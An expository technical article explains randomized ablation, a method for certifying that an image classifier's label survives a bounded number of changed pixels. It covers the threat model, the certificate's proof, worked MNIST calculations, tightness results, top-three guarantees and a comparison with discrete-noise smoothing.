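# Certifying image classifiers against changed pixels by randomized ablation

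## What is guaranteed, and against which attacker

Randomized ablation is a way of building an image classifier whose answer provably stays the same when somebody changes a limited number of pixels in the image. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019; published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020) introduced the method. It makes many copies of the image, keeps a small random set of pixels in each copy and marks the rest as missing. A neural network then labels every copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. A more one-sided vote can provably withstand more changed pixels. The certificate is the number of changed pixels the vote can withstand, calculated separately for each image.

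Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures in ten classes at 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, usually at 224 by 224 pixels. The number of pixels in an image, written d, is therefore 784 for MNIST, 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 50,176 for ImageNet at that size.

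### Few-pixel attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person still sees the same thing in it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used ways to measure the size of the alteration. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to a small L∞ distance may alter every pixel, but only slightly. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, so an attacker limited to a given L0 distance may change up to that many pixels, anywhere in the image and to any values.

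In the extreme case, the attacker can change only one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each candidate attack by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. Their evolutionary search started with 400 candidates and combined and replaced them for up to 100 rounds, using only the network's class probabilities. It found a pixel change that fooled the network for 23% to 35% of the images in the original CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network. Against AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, it succeeded on 16% of images.

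Attacks have since become much stronger. The search in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) keeps a set of changed pixels, uses the network's gradient to suggest swaps, and accepts a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. A standard CIFAR-10 network labels 6% of the test images correctly when the search may change five pixels, and 0.1% when it may change ten.

People cope far better with changed pixels. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes an experiment with 349 participants in which nearly everyone recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of their pixels distorted, or about 44 pixels on MNIST. But according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), 25 changed pixels can be enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently. A guarantee covering many more pixels than that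 would not be desirable for every image, since the digit may have become another one.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

Defences against few-pixel attacks have a discouraging record. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class probabilities of a first one, with a setting that makes the second network's internal scores very large. It cut the success rate of a known L0 attack on MNIST to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attack failed because the large scores threw off its choice of pixels. They divided the scores by a constant, made two other small changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average, which showed that the defence had left the network as vulnerable as before.

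Another defence compressed each image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it, to reduce the effect of the altered pixels. Its inventors reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. The attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* computed gradients through the compression and the network together. It had to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to cause a misclassification, about the same as for an undefended network.

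Even a better attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a still better one might lower it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a CIFAR-10 network called sTRADES, which was trained on attacks of a particular gradient-based kind. When an attack of that kind can change 20 pixels, the network still classifies 84% of images correctly. Under the newer search, the figure drops to 58%, which is closer to the network's true robustness but might still be too high. A proof gives a lower limit instead, and no future attack can push the network's accuracy below it.

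### From noise to missing pixels

It is hard to prove properties of a neural network directly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that methods for determining exactly whether an adversarial example exists did not yet scale beyond networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by proving something about a vote instead. It takes any network, called the base classifier, and runs it on many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. A label's vote share, p, is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random noisy copy.

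The vote is stable because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. A noisy copy of the attacked image could almost as easily have come from the original, so the two images must produce similar vote shares. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no change within the limit can overturn it. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works internally, so the classifier can be any size.

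Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel value and proved a stronger guarantee in L2 distance than earlier work had. The guarantee suits an attacker who makes small changes, but it fits the L0 attack badly. Turning one colour value from fully off to fully on moves the image an L2 distance of 1, and at that distance their best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 37%. They suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other kinds of attack.

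Dropping pixels was already in use as a defence before Levine and Feizi gave it a guarantee. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained networks on images with most of their values set to zero. Natural images are redundant enough that a CIFAR-10 network still reached 83.0% accuracy with 90% of the values removed, compared with 93.9% for the same design on full images. They also measured accuracy under attack, including attacks that could change 3% of the pixels. These results, like those once reported for distillation, did not prove that the defence would withstand other attacks.

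If an attacker changes only a few pixels, most of the ablated copies contain none of them, because each copy retains only a few pixels picked at random. A copy with no changed pixels is the same as it was before the attack, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only the other copies' votes can change. On MNIST, with k = 45 retained pixels out of 784, a single changed pixel appears in about 6% of the copies. Eight changed pixels leave about 62% of the copies untouched, no matter which pixels the attacker chooses or what values it gives them. The formula for the radius, which follows from this, is in the next section.

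A toy image that Levine and Feizi use to fix their notation shows the operation in full. It has five binary pixels, [0, 1, 1, 0, 1], where 0 is black and 1 is white, and each copy keeps three of them. Suppose the random draw picks positions 2, 4 and 5. The ablated copy is then

[null, 1, null, 0, 1].

The 0 in position 4 means that the image has a black pixel there, while the null values in positions 1 and 3 give no information about those pixels. Painting the removed pixels black instead would turn the copy into [0, 1, 0, 0, 1], and the network could no longer distinguish a black pixel from a missing one. The copy would also wrongly show position 3 as black, when it was white in the original.

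If an attacker flips pixels 1 and 3, the image becomes [1, 1, 0, 0, 1]. The copy that keeps positions 2, 4 and 5 is still [null, 1, null, 0, 1], so its vote cannot change. But of the ten ways to choose three positions out of five, this is the only one that avoids both flipped pixels, and the attacker could change the other nine votes. Keeping three pixels out of five is far too many for the method to be useful, so on real images the retained fraction k/d is small.

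### Radius, accuracy and median

The certified radius of an image, ρ, is the largest number of changed pixels for which the label provably stays the same. Running a large network on every possible ablated copy is infeasible, so the vote shares are estimated from a random sample, and each certificate has a small accepted chance of being wrong, the failure probability α. Levine and Feizi set α at 5% unless they state otherwise.

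Each certified radius applies to a single image. The usual measure for a whole test set is the certified accuracy at ρ, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ρ. An attacker who changes up to ρ pixels in every test image cannot reduce accuracy below this share, apart from sampling error.

The median certified robustness is the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Misclassified images count as failures at every radius, including zero. Suppose five test images have the results {N/A, N/A, 1, 2, 3}, where N/A marks an image that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Certified accuracy is 60% at ρ = 1 and 40% at ρ = 2, so the median is 1. Excluding the two misclassified images would raise it to 2. A radius of 0, unlike N/A, means that the classifier labels the image correctly but the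 certificate does not cover even one changed pixel.

This convention matters a great deal on ImageNet, because many images are mislabeled even without an attack. With 1,000 retained pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier has a median certificate of 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over those it labels correctly. With 500 retained pixels, the medians are 0 and 63. Accuracy in that case is only 52.75%, so the median over all images falls to zero if even a small share of the correctly labeled ones can't be certified. When accuracy is that close to 50%, certified accuracy at several radii is more informative than the median.

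### Pixels or colour channels

A colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so an attack that alters all three could count as one change or three. Carlini and Wagner count it as one, since they treat two pixels as different if any of their colours differ. They did not consider it meaningful to let an attacker alter one colour of a pixel but not the others. Levine and Feizi count changes the same way, as does recent work on exact verification such as *FocusBranch* (2026).

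*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) counts changed colour values rather than changed pixels. It is the main paper on discrete noise, the rival scheme that replaces values with random ones instead of removing them. It treats an ImageNet picture as 224 × 224 × 3 separate values, 150,528 in all, so a radius of 1 covers a change to one colour of one pixel, and a radius of 3 is needed to cover a pixel that changes completely. Its best certified accuracy on ImageNet is 53.8% at radius 1 and 33.8% at radius 3, and a one-pixel result for ablation should be compared with the 33.8%. A certificate for ρ whole pixels also covers any change to ρ single colour values, so it also holds at radius ρ in the paper's count. On MNIST, which has only grey values, the two counts are the same.

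### Inside and outside the guarantee

The changed pixels may lie anywhere, including side by side, so a sticker or patch of m by m pixels is an L0 attack with ρ = m². A certificate for 8 pixels covers every 2 by 2 patch but not a 3 by 3 patch, which has 9 pixels. Such a certificate is a poor choice against patches alone, because it must also cover scattered changes that a patch attacker cannot make. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that general ablation therefore achieves rather low certified accuracies on patches.

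Beyond ρ pixels the certificate means nothing either way. An attack with one more pixel may exist or may not.

The guarantee also does not cover small changes spread over the whole image. If every pixel changes slightly, every ablated copy retains only changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see. A slight rotation is also not covered, because it can alter most of the pixels.

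A certificate shows that a label is stable, but it is most often misread as showing that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 0.75. It certifies every input but is mostly wrong. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is clean. Both points hold for ablation. On a test set, the true labels are known and certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no such check.

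The certificate is still useful in deployment. Suppose a received image has a certified radius of 8 and no attacker could have changed more than 8 pixels. The clean original then lies within 8 pixels of the received image, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. Any attack therefore had no effect on the label, though the label may still be wrong. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit on the attacker, which no calculation on the image can confirm.

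Finally, the certificate takes the trained base classifier as given. An attacker who tampers with the training data can cause the classifier to learn a wrong label, and ablation will then certify that label as readily as a correct one. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the coverage of a smoothing guarantee depends on what the method randomizes, and ablation randomizes only the pixels of the image being classified.

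## Computing the certified radius from the votes

The certificate depends on one inequality, for which Levine and Feizi give a short proof. Changing ρ pixels cannot move any label's vote share by more than the probability that a random ablated copy retains at least one of the changed pixels. This hit probability, Δ, depends only on the number of pixels in the image, the number retained and the number changed, and not on the network, the picture or the attacker's choice of pixels and colours. Once Δ is known, turning a vote share into a certified radius takes a subtraction and a comparison.

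### How far a vote share can move

Let x be the original image and x′ the attacked one, which differs from x in at most ρ pixels. Let T be the random set of k retained positions, with every such set equally likely. Write p(x) for a label's vote share on the original image and p(x′) for its share on the attacked image. Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1 states that, for every label,

|p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

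Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

The proof sorts the draws into two groups. A draw misses if T contains none of the changed pixels, and it hits if T contains at least one. Each vote share is then the sum of two parts:

p(x) = P(label on x, and T misses) + P(label on x, and T hits)

p(x′) = P(label on x′, and T misses) + P(label on x′, and T hits)

When the draw misses, the two ablated copies are identical, and the base classifier gives them the same label. So the "misses" parts are equal, and they cancel when we subtract one line from the other:

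p(x′) − p(x) = P(label on x′, and T hits) − P(label on x, and T hits).

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and P(T hits). Their difference therefore lies between −P(T hits) and +P(T hits).

If the attacker changes exactly ρ of the d pixels, C(d − ρ, k) of the C(d, k) possible draws contain only unchanged pixels, so the hit probability is Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k). If the attacker changes fewer pixels, the hit probability is smaller. In the five-pixel image of the previous section, with three pixels retained and two changed, Δ = 1 − C(3, 3) / C(5, 3) = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which agrees with the one untouched copy out of ten.

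The proof's only assumption about the base classifier is that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The inputs therefore need not be images, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies the same count to changed words in a prompt for a language model.

For calculation, it is easier to write the ratio as a product with one factor per changed pixel:

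1 − Δ = (1 − k/d) × (1 − k/(d − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(d − ρ + 1)).

The first factor is the probability that the draw misses one particular changed pixel. Each later factor is the probability that it misses the next changed pixel, given that it has missed all the earlier ones. Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before because the k retained pixels must come from fewer remaining positions.

### From the inequality to a certificate

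Suppose a label has vote share p on the original image. On any image within ρ changed pixels, its share is at least p − Δ. If that is more than one half, no other label can have as many votes, and the smoothed classifier must return the same label. This gives the majority condition:

p − Δ > 0.5.

The certified radius is the largest ρ that satisfies the condition. Since Δ grows with ρ, a program can find this radius by raising ρ one pixel at a time until the condition fails.

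A label can also win with less than half the votes, as long as every rival has fewer. The attack can take at most Δ from the leading label and give at most Δ to the runner-up, so the leader stays ahead if it satisfies the gap condition:

top share − runner-up share > 2Δ.

The two conditions are equivalent when the runner-up has all the votes that the leader does not, which is always the case with two classes. The runner-up's share is then 1 − p, so the gap is 2p − 1, and 2p − 1 > 2Δ is the same as p − Δ > 0.5. With more classes, the remaining votes may be split among several labels, and the gap condition can then certify a larger radius. It never certifies a smaller one if the vote shares are known exactly.

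The gap condition can certify substantially more pixels than the majority condition. On MNIST with 45 retained pixels, if the leading label has 70% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the majority condition requires Δ below 0.20 and certifies 3 pixels, while the gap condition requires Δ below 0.30 and certifies 6. If the leader has 45% and the runner-up 15%, the majority condition certifies nothing, while the gap condition certifies 2 pixels.

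In practice, p is a cautious lower estimate from a sample of copies, and the gap condition also needs an upper estimate for every other class. All these estimates must hold at once, so each has to be more cautious. Levine and Feizi expected this to cause greater error when there are many classes, and used the majority condition in their experiments.

The gap condition did better in later measurements, even with 1,000 classes. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2022) compared the two ways of estimating on 500 test images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Bounding the rivals separately raised certified accuracy at 5 pixels from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet and from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10. The gain must come from the tighter limit on the runner-up, because estimating all the shares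 together makes the lower estimate of the top share slightly worse. The gain is modest because most images that can be certified at 5 pixels have a very one-sided vote, which leaves little for any rival.

### MNIST with 45 retained pixels

With d = 784 and k = 45, the first factor of the product is 739/784, or 0.943, so one changed pixel gives Δ = 0.057. Multiplying by the next factors in turn gives the following values for the majority condition.

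| Changed pixels ρ | Hit probability Δ | Vote share p must exceed | Largest tolerable share of other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 | 44.3% |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 | 38.8% |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 | 28.9% |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.799 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 | 12.2% |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 0.511 | 1.011 | impossible |

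An image with a vote share of 0.90 has a certified radius of 8. Changing 8 pixels can lower its share to no less than 0.522, which is still a majority, but changing 9 could lower it to 0.486. A share of 0.93 gives a certified radius of 9.

Each extra pixel in the radius requires another three to six percentage points of the vote. These steps become slightly smaller as the radius grows, but each removes a larger fraction of the votes that can still go to other classes. Moving from 1 pixel to 2 reduces that share by about an eighth, while moving from 10 to 11 cuts it by more than half. At 12 pixels, more than half of all copies contain a changed pixel, so even a unanimous vote on the original image is not enough, and no classifier can have a certified radius above 11 in this setting, however well it is trained.

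### An approximation and a ceiling

When k is small compared with d and only a few pixels change, all the factors in the product are close to 1 − k/d. The product is then about (1 − k/d)^ρ, which is in turn close to e^(−ρk/d). Putting this into the majority condition gives

e^(−ρk/d) > 1.5 − p,

and taking logarithms gives

ρ ≈ (d/k) · ln(1 / (1.5 − p)).

At p = 1, the logarithm is ln 2, so the largest radius that any vote can certify is about 0.69 · d/k.

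The power (1 − k/d)^ρ is also the exact probability of a miss if each pixel is kept independently with probability k/d. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) used this kind of ablation on graphs, such as citation networks, where an attacker controls several nodes and each random copy masks some of them. They proved that independent masking gives a slightly smaller Δ than masking a fixed number. For 8 changed pixels on MNIST, Δ is 0.377 with independent masking and 0.378 with a fixed number, so the choice hardly affects the radius.

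The approximation always overestimates the radius, because both simplifications overstate the chance of a miss. For MNIST with 45 retained pixels and p = 0.90, it gives 8.9, while the true radius is 8. At p = 1, it gives 12.1, while the true maximum is 11. The approximation is useful for planning an experiment, but a certificate needs the exact product.

A simple estimate also gives a lower bound on the certified radius. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* describes the classifier as having k chances to pick one of ρ attacked pixels out of d. Adding the probabilities of those chances gives Δ ≤ ρk/d, so every radius below (d/k) · (p − 0.5) is certified. For p = 0.90 on MNIST, this guarantees 6 pixels. The estimate is lower than the true radius of 8 because the sum counts a copy with two attacked pixels twice.

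The approximation depends on the image size d and the number of retained pixels k only through the fraction k/d. The method can therefore certify more changed pixels in a larger image only if the classifier can work from a smaller fraction of it. Retaining 45 pixels keeps 5.7% of an MNIST image and gives a ceiling of 11 changed pixels. Retaining 75 keeps 7.3% of a CIFAR-10 image and gives a ceiling of 9, while retaining 1,000 keeps 2.0% of an ImageNet image and gives a ceiling of 34.

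For that ImageNet setting, Levine and Feizi's median radius over correctly labelled images was 33, one pixel below the limit. At least half of those images had a vote share above 98.5%, and a better network could have added at most one pixel to their certificates. Keeping fewer pixels would raise the limit but make each copy harder to label. The section on choosing how many pixels to keep discusses this trade-off.

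With Gaussian noise, the certified radius has no such ceiling. The noise can turn the original or the attacked image into any noisy copy, although some copies are much less likely than others. If the base classifier gives one label to essentially all noisy copies of the original, it therefore gives that label to essentially all noisy copies of every other image too. Under ablation, an attacked image produces copies that the original could not, and a unanimous vote on the original gives no information about them.

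Scholten and colleagues found the same limit for graphs. If each node is masked with probability 0.85, a copy hides all attacked nodes with probability 0.52 when there are 4, but only 0.44 when there are 5, so the radius cannot exceed 4. Their certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 sampled copies, whereas an earlier method with random noise used a million. They suspect this is because the radius is limited, so estimating vote shares near 1 very precisely brings little benefit.

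### Whether the votes could support a larger radius

Levine and Feizi's proof makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker controls the vote on every copy that contains a changed pixel. Even so, Jia and colleagues proved that no argument can certify a larger radius from the same votes if nothing else is known about the base classifier. A certificate with this property is called tight.

Their argument considers every ablated copy that the original or the attacked image can produce. These copies fall into three groups:

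- Original-only copies retain at least one of the changed pixels, with its original value.
- Attacked-only copies retain at least one of the changed pixels, with its new value.
- Shared copies retain none of the changed pixels, so both images can produce them.

There are C(d − ρ, k) shared copies, and the original-only and attacked-only groups each have C(d, k) − C(d − ρ, k) members. Every copy that an image can produce has probability 1/C(d, k). A random copy of either image is therefore a shared copy with probability 1 − Δ and a member of that image's own group with probability Δ.

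The worst possible base classifier gives the leading label a share p of the votes on the original image and as small a share as possible on the attacked one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from the theory of statistical tests, this classifier places the label's votes first on the copies whose probability under the original image is highest relative to their probability under the attacked image. These are the original-only copies, which can hold a share Δ of the votes, and the attack removes all of it. The remaining p − Δ falls on shared copies, where the attack cannot remove it. The leading label therefore keeps exactly p − Δ, as in Theorem 1.

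Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe the same reasoning as a knapsack problem. The designer fills a bag with copies until their total probability under the original image is p, while keeping their total probability under the attacked image as low as possible. Original-only copies have zero probability under the attacked image, so they go in first. If p is less than Δ, they fill the bag alone, and the label may lose every vote. Chen and colleagues apply this to text in which each word is masked independently, and they too find that no certificate based on the vote share alone can guarantee more.

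The worst-case classifier is easy to describe in full:

1. It gives the leading label to every original-only copy.
2. It gives the runner-up label to every attacked-only copy.
3. It divides the shared copies among the labels so that the vote shares on the original image come out as observed.

On MNIST with 45 retained pixels, suppose the leader has 90% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and an attacker changes 9 pixels. The attack affects the 41.4% of ablated copies that retain at least one of those pixels. Suppose the classifier assigns all of these copies to the leader before the attack and to the runner-up after it. The other 58.6% of copies are unchanged, and they still give the leader 48.6% of the total vote and the runner-up 10%. The runner-up then wins by 51.4% to 48.6%. This classifier produces exactly the observed votes on the original image, so no valid method could certify 9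 pixels from those votes.

Suppose each copy of the five-pixel image [0, 1, 1, 0, 1], where 0 is black and 1 is white, keeps only one pixel, so there are five possible copies. A base classifier labels the copies that show pixels 1, 3, 4 and 5 "cat" and the copy that shows pixel 2 "dog", so the vote share for "cat" is 0.8. One changed pixel gives Δ = 0.2, and 0.8 − 0.2 is above one half, so the certified radius is at least 1. Two changed pixels give Δ = 0.4, and 0.8 − 0.4 is below one half, so the condition fails. These votes alone cannot certify a radius of 2, because the classifier might also label a copy "dog" if it shows pixel 1 as white or pixel 3 as black. An attacker who flips both pixels would then change the vote from 4–1 for "cat" to 3–2 for "dog".

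Jia and colleagues' theorem is exact for the top label. At one pixel beyond the radius, the top label loses or ties the vote for some base classifier that satisfies the known limits on the vote shares. This result applies to the gap condition, which uses what is known about the runner-up. The majority condition is just as tight when only the top label's share is known, because the runner-up might then have all the other votes.

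### Rounding the vote shares

Jia and colleagues round the estimated vote shares, so their radius can be larger than Levine and Feizi's. There are only C(d, k) possible copies, so every true share is a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k). A lower limit on a share that falls between two multiples can therefore be rounded up to the next multiple, and an upper limit on a rival's share can be rounded down.

In the five-pixel example, vote shares are multiples of 0.2, so if sampling shows that "cat" has at least 0.65 of the vote, its true share must be at least 0.8. The majority condition for one changed pixel fails at 0.65, since 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, but holds at 0.8, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

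For real images, the multiples are too close together for rounding to matter. An MNIST image with 45 retained pixels has about 4 × 10^73 possible copies, so rounding changes a share by less than 10^-73. This could change a certificate only if the estimate were that close to a threshold. Jia and colleagues report negligible differences between the two radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using their own formula for both methods. Their main contribution for the top label is therefore the proof that the simple formula was already the best possible.

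### Keeping a label among the top three

Many image-recognition services return several likely labels instead of one. For these services, the useful guarantee is that the correct label stays on the list. This is easier to certify because an attacker has to give several other labels more votes than the correct one to remove it, and must divide the votes gained from changed copies among them.

Suppose the smoothed classifier returns the three labels with the most votes. Let q1 ≤ q2 ≤ q3 be the vote shares of the three strongest rivals, in rising order. The correct label, with share p, is certain to stay on the list if p − Δ is greater than at least one of these numbers:

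- q1 + Δ
- (q1 + q2 + Δ) / 2
- (q1 + q2 + q3 + Δ) / 3

The left side is the share of the vote that the correct label is sure to keep. Each number on the right is an upper limit on the share to which the attacker can raise the lowest member of a group of rivals. The limit holds because the attacker has only Δ of the vote to distribute among the group, and the group's lowest member cannot be above the group's average. For a list with only one label, the condition reduces to the gap condition.

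Suppose an MNIST classifier that retains 45 pixels gives the correct label 40% of the votes and its strongest rivals 30%, 15% and 10%. Certifying the correct label as the top label would require Δ below 0.05, half its lead over the runner-up. Even one changed pixel makes Δ larger than that, so the label has no top-label certificate for any change. With three changed pixels, only 16.3% of the copies contain a changed pixel, so the correct label keeps at least 23.7% of the votes. To push it out of the top three, the attacker would have to raise the 15% rival by 8.7 points and the 10% rival by 13.7, or 22.4 points in all. That is more than the 16.3% of votes the attacker can change, so the label is certain to stay in the top three.

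The largest possible radius also rises to about (d/k) · ln 4, twice the limit for a single label. This limit applies when the vote is unanimous, because the rivals then start with no votes and the condition becomes 1 − Δ > Δ/3, or Δ < 0.75.

For lists of more than one label, Jia and colleagues' radius is almost tight, meaning that no method can certify more than one additional pixel from the same information. The possible one-pixel gap arises because ablated copies cannot be split. To defeat the certificate, a worst-case classifier must divide the copies it gains from the changed pixels among several other labels so that each ties with the correct label, and an exactly even division may not exist. Changing one more pixel provides enough extra copies to make up the difference.

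Jia and colleagues tested the extension with 50 retained pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, using 100,000 ablated copies per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. They compared it with one of their earlier certificates, which uses Gaussian noise and guarantees the top three labels within an L2 distance. Changing ρ colour pixels can move an image by an L2 distance of up to √(3ρ), or 3.87 for 5 pixels, so an L2 certificate of that size also covers ρ pixels.

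| Certified top-three accuracy | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ablation | 74.0% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, converted from L2 | 32.6% | 23.2% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ablation | 88.6% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10, converted from L2 | 24.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

On ImageNet, ablation certifies 69.2% of the images at 5 pixels, against 9.0% for the converted L2 certificate. The setup favours the L2 method, because Jia and colleagues picked the best of five noise levels for it at each number of pixels, while ablation retained the same number of pixels throughout. The L2 certificate does much worse because it must also cover every other change of the same L2 size, including slight changes to all the pixels, which an L0 attacker cannot make.

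Certifying that the correct label stays in the top three, rather than in first place, raises ablation's certified accuracy at 5 pixels from 60.8% to 69.2% on ImageNet and from 63.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10. Some of the additional images have the correct label in second or third place even without an attack, and others have it in first place but with too small a lead to certify that it stays there.

### Real networks and the worst case

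Tightness means that the votes alone cannot prove a larger radius. A particular network may still have no successful attack just outside its certified radius. The worst-case classifier outputs the correct label whenever one of the chosen pixels is retained in its original colour, and the same wrong label whenever one is retained in its new colour, regardless of the other 44 retained pixels. Training a network on digits does not encourage this behaviour.

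The proof of Theorem 1 shows why a real network can be more robust than its certificate guarantees. The exact change in a label's vote share is the difference between its votes among the hit copies before and after the attack. The certificate is computed as if the label had all of the hit copies' votes before the attack and none afterwards.

If 9 pixels change in the earlier MNIST image with a vote share of 0.90, 41.4% of the copies are hit. If the label's share of those hit copies falls from 90%, the same as its overall share, to 50%, its overall vote share falls from 0.90 to about 0.73. This is still far above the 0.486 that the certificate allows for. Levine and Feizi's experiments on MNIST are consistent with this example, since the attack they tried had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with a median certificate of 8.

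For a particular set of changed pixels, the votes on the original image can be used to compute β, the fraction of hit copies that voted for the label before the attack. The label can then lose at most βΔ instead of Δ. How many hit copies keep their label cannot be computed from these votes, because it depends on colours the attacker has yet to choose. *MaskPure* (2024), which masks and refills words to protect text classifiers, uses a bound of this form. In the MNIST example, β = 0.9 would extend the radius from 8 pixels to 9.

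β depends on which pixels the attacker changes, so a valid certificate needs a value that holds for every possible set of changed pixels. There are about 3 × 10^20 ways to choose 9 pixels out of 784, too many to check separately. An average over random sets would not be enough, since an attacker may deliberately choose pixels on which the correct votes depend.

Other work obtains larger certificates by using different information about the classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the certificate for Gaussian noise to use the gradient of the vote shares, which measures how quickly they change as the image changes. The certified region then extends farther in some directions than in others. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves limits on how much this gradient information can enlarge the certificate.

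In the graph networks that Scholten and colleagues certify, information travels only along edges, so they randomly delete edges as well as masking nodes. In one of their settings, a copy leaves a node unmasked with probability 0.206 and keeps an edge with probability 0.69. An attacked node two edges away, with a single path to the node being classified, can influence the result only if it is unmasked and both edges remain, which lowers its hit probability from 0.206 to 0.098. This reduction isn't available for an ordinary image classifier, because any retained pixel may affect its answer.

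## Ablation or random-value noise

A defender can replace pixels with random values instead of removing them. Lee and colleagues built their certificate on this scheme, called discrete noise, at about the same time as Levine and Feizi built theirs on ablation. For a given vote share, discrete noise certifies at least as many changed pixels as ablation. But ablation has produced larger certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because networks label ablated copies correctly far more often than noisy ones.

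### How random values change the proof

Discrete noise keeps each value in the image with probability κ, independently of the others, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, all equally likely. On a black-and-white image, this means flipping each pixel with probability 1 − κ. The five-pixel image [0, 1, 1, 0, 1] might become [0, 0, 1, 0, 1], with no sign that the second pixel was changed, whereas an ablated copy would have a null value there.

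Under ablation, a copy that retains a changed pixel can come from only one of the two images, the original or the attacked one. Under discrete noise, any value may turn up at any position, so both images can produce every copy and differ only in how likely they are to produce it. Lee and colleagues therefore group the copies by their likelihood ratio, a copy's probability under the original image divided by its probability under the attacked one.

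Suppose κ = 0.8 and the attacker turns one black pixel white. The images agree everywhere else, so only that pixel affects the ratio.

| Changed pixel in the noisy copy | Probability under the original | Probability under the attacked image | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

As with ablation, the worst-case base classifier gives the leading label to the copies with the highest ratio first, until the label has its observed share p. If p = 0.9, the label gets all the copies with a black pixel, which make up 0.8 of the original's copies but only 0.2 of the attacked image's. The remaining 0.1 must come from copies with a white pixel, which are four times as common after the attack, so they contribute 0.4. The label ends with at least 0.6 of the votes and keeps its majority. The break-even point solves

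0.2 + 4 × (p − 0.8) = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.875. An image needs a vote share above 87.5% for a one-pixel certificate.

Ablation that retained 80% of the pixels could not certify even one changed pixel, because 80% of the copies would contain that pixel. Lee and colleagues show that with discrete noise, the required vote share reaches 1 only when the attacker may change every value in the image. But the required share can come extremely close to 1 with far fewer changes, and sampling cannot confirm a share that high.

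### From four days to 2.5 milliseconds

To extend this calculation to larger images and radii, Lee and colleagues grouped the possible copies by how many values differ from the original image and how many differ from the attacked image. All copies in a group have the same likelihood ratio. A formula gives the number of copies in each group, and a program sorts the groups by ratio and assigns votes to them in order until the attacked image's vote share reaches one half. The original image's vote share at that point is the threshold for that radius.

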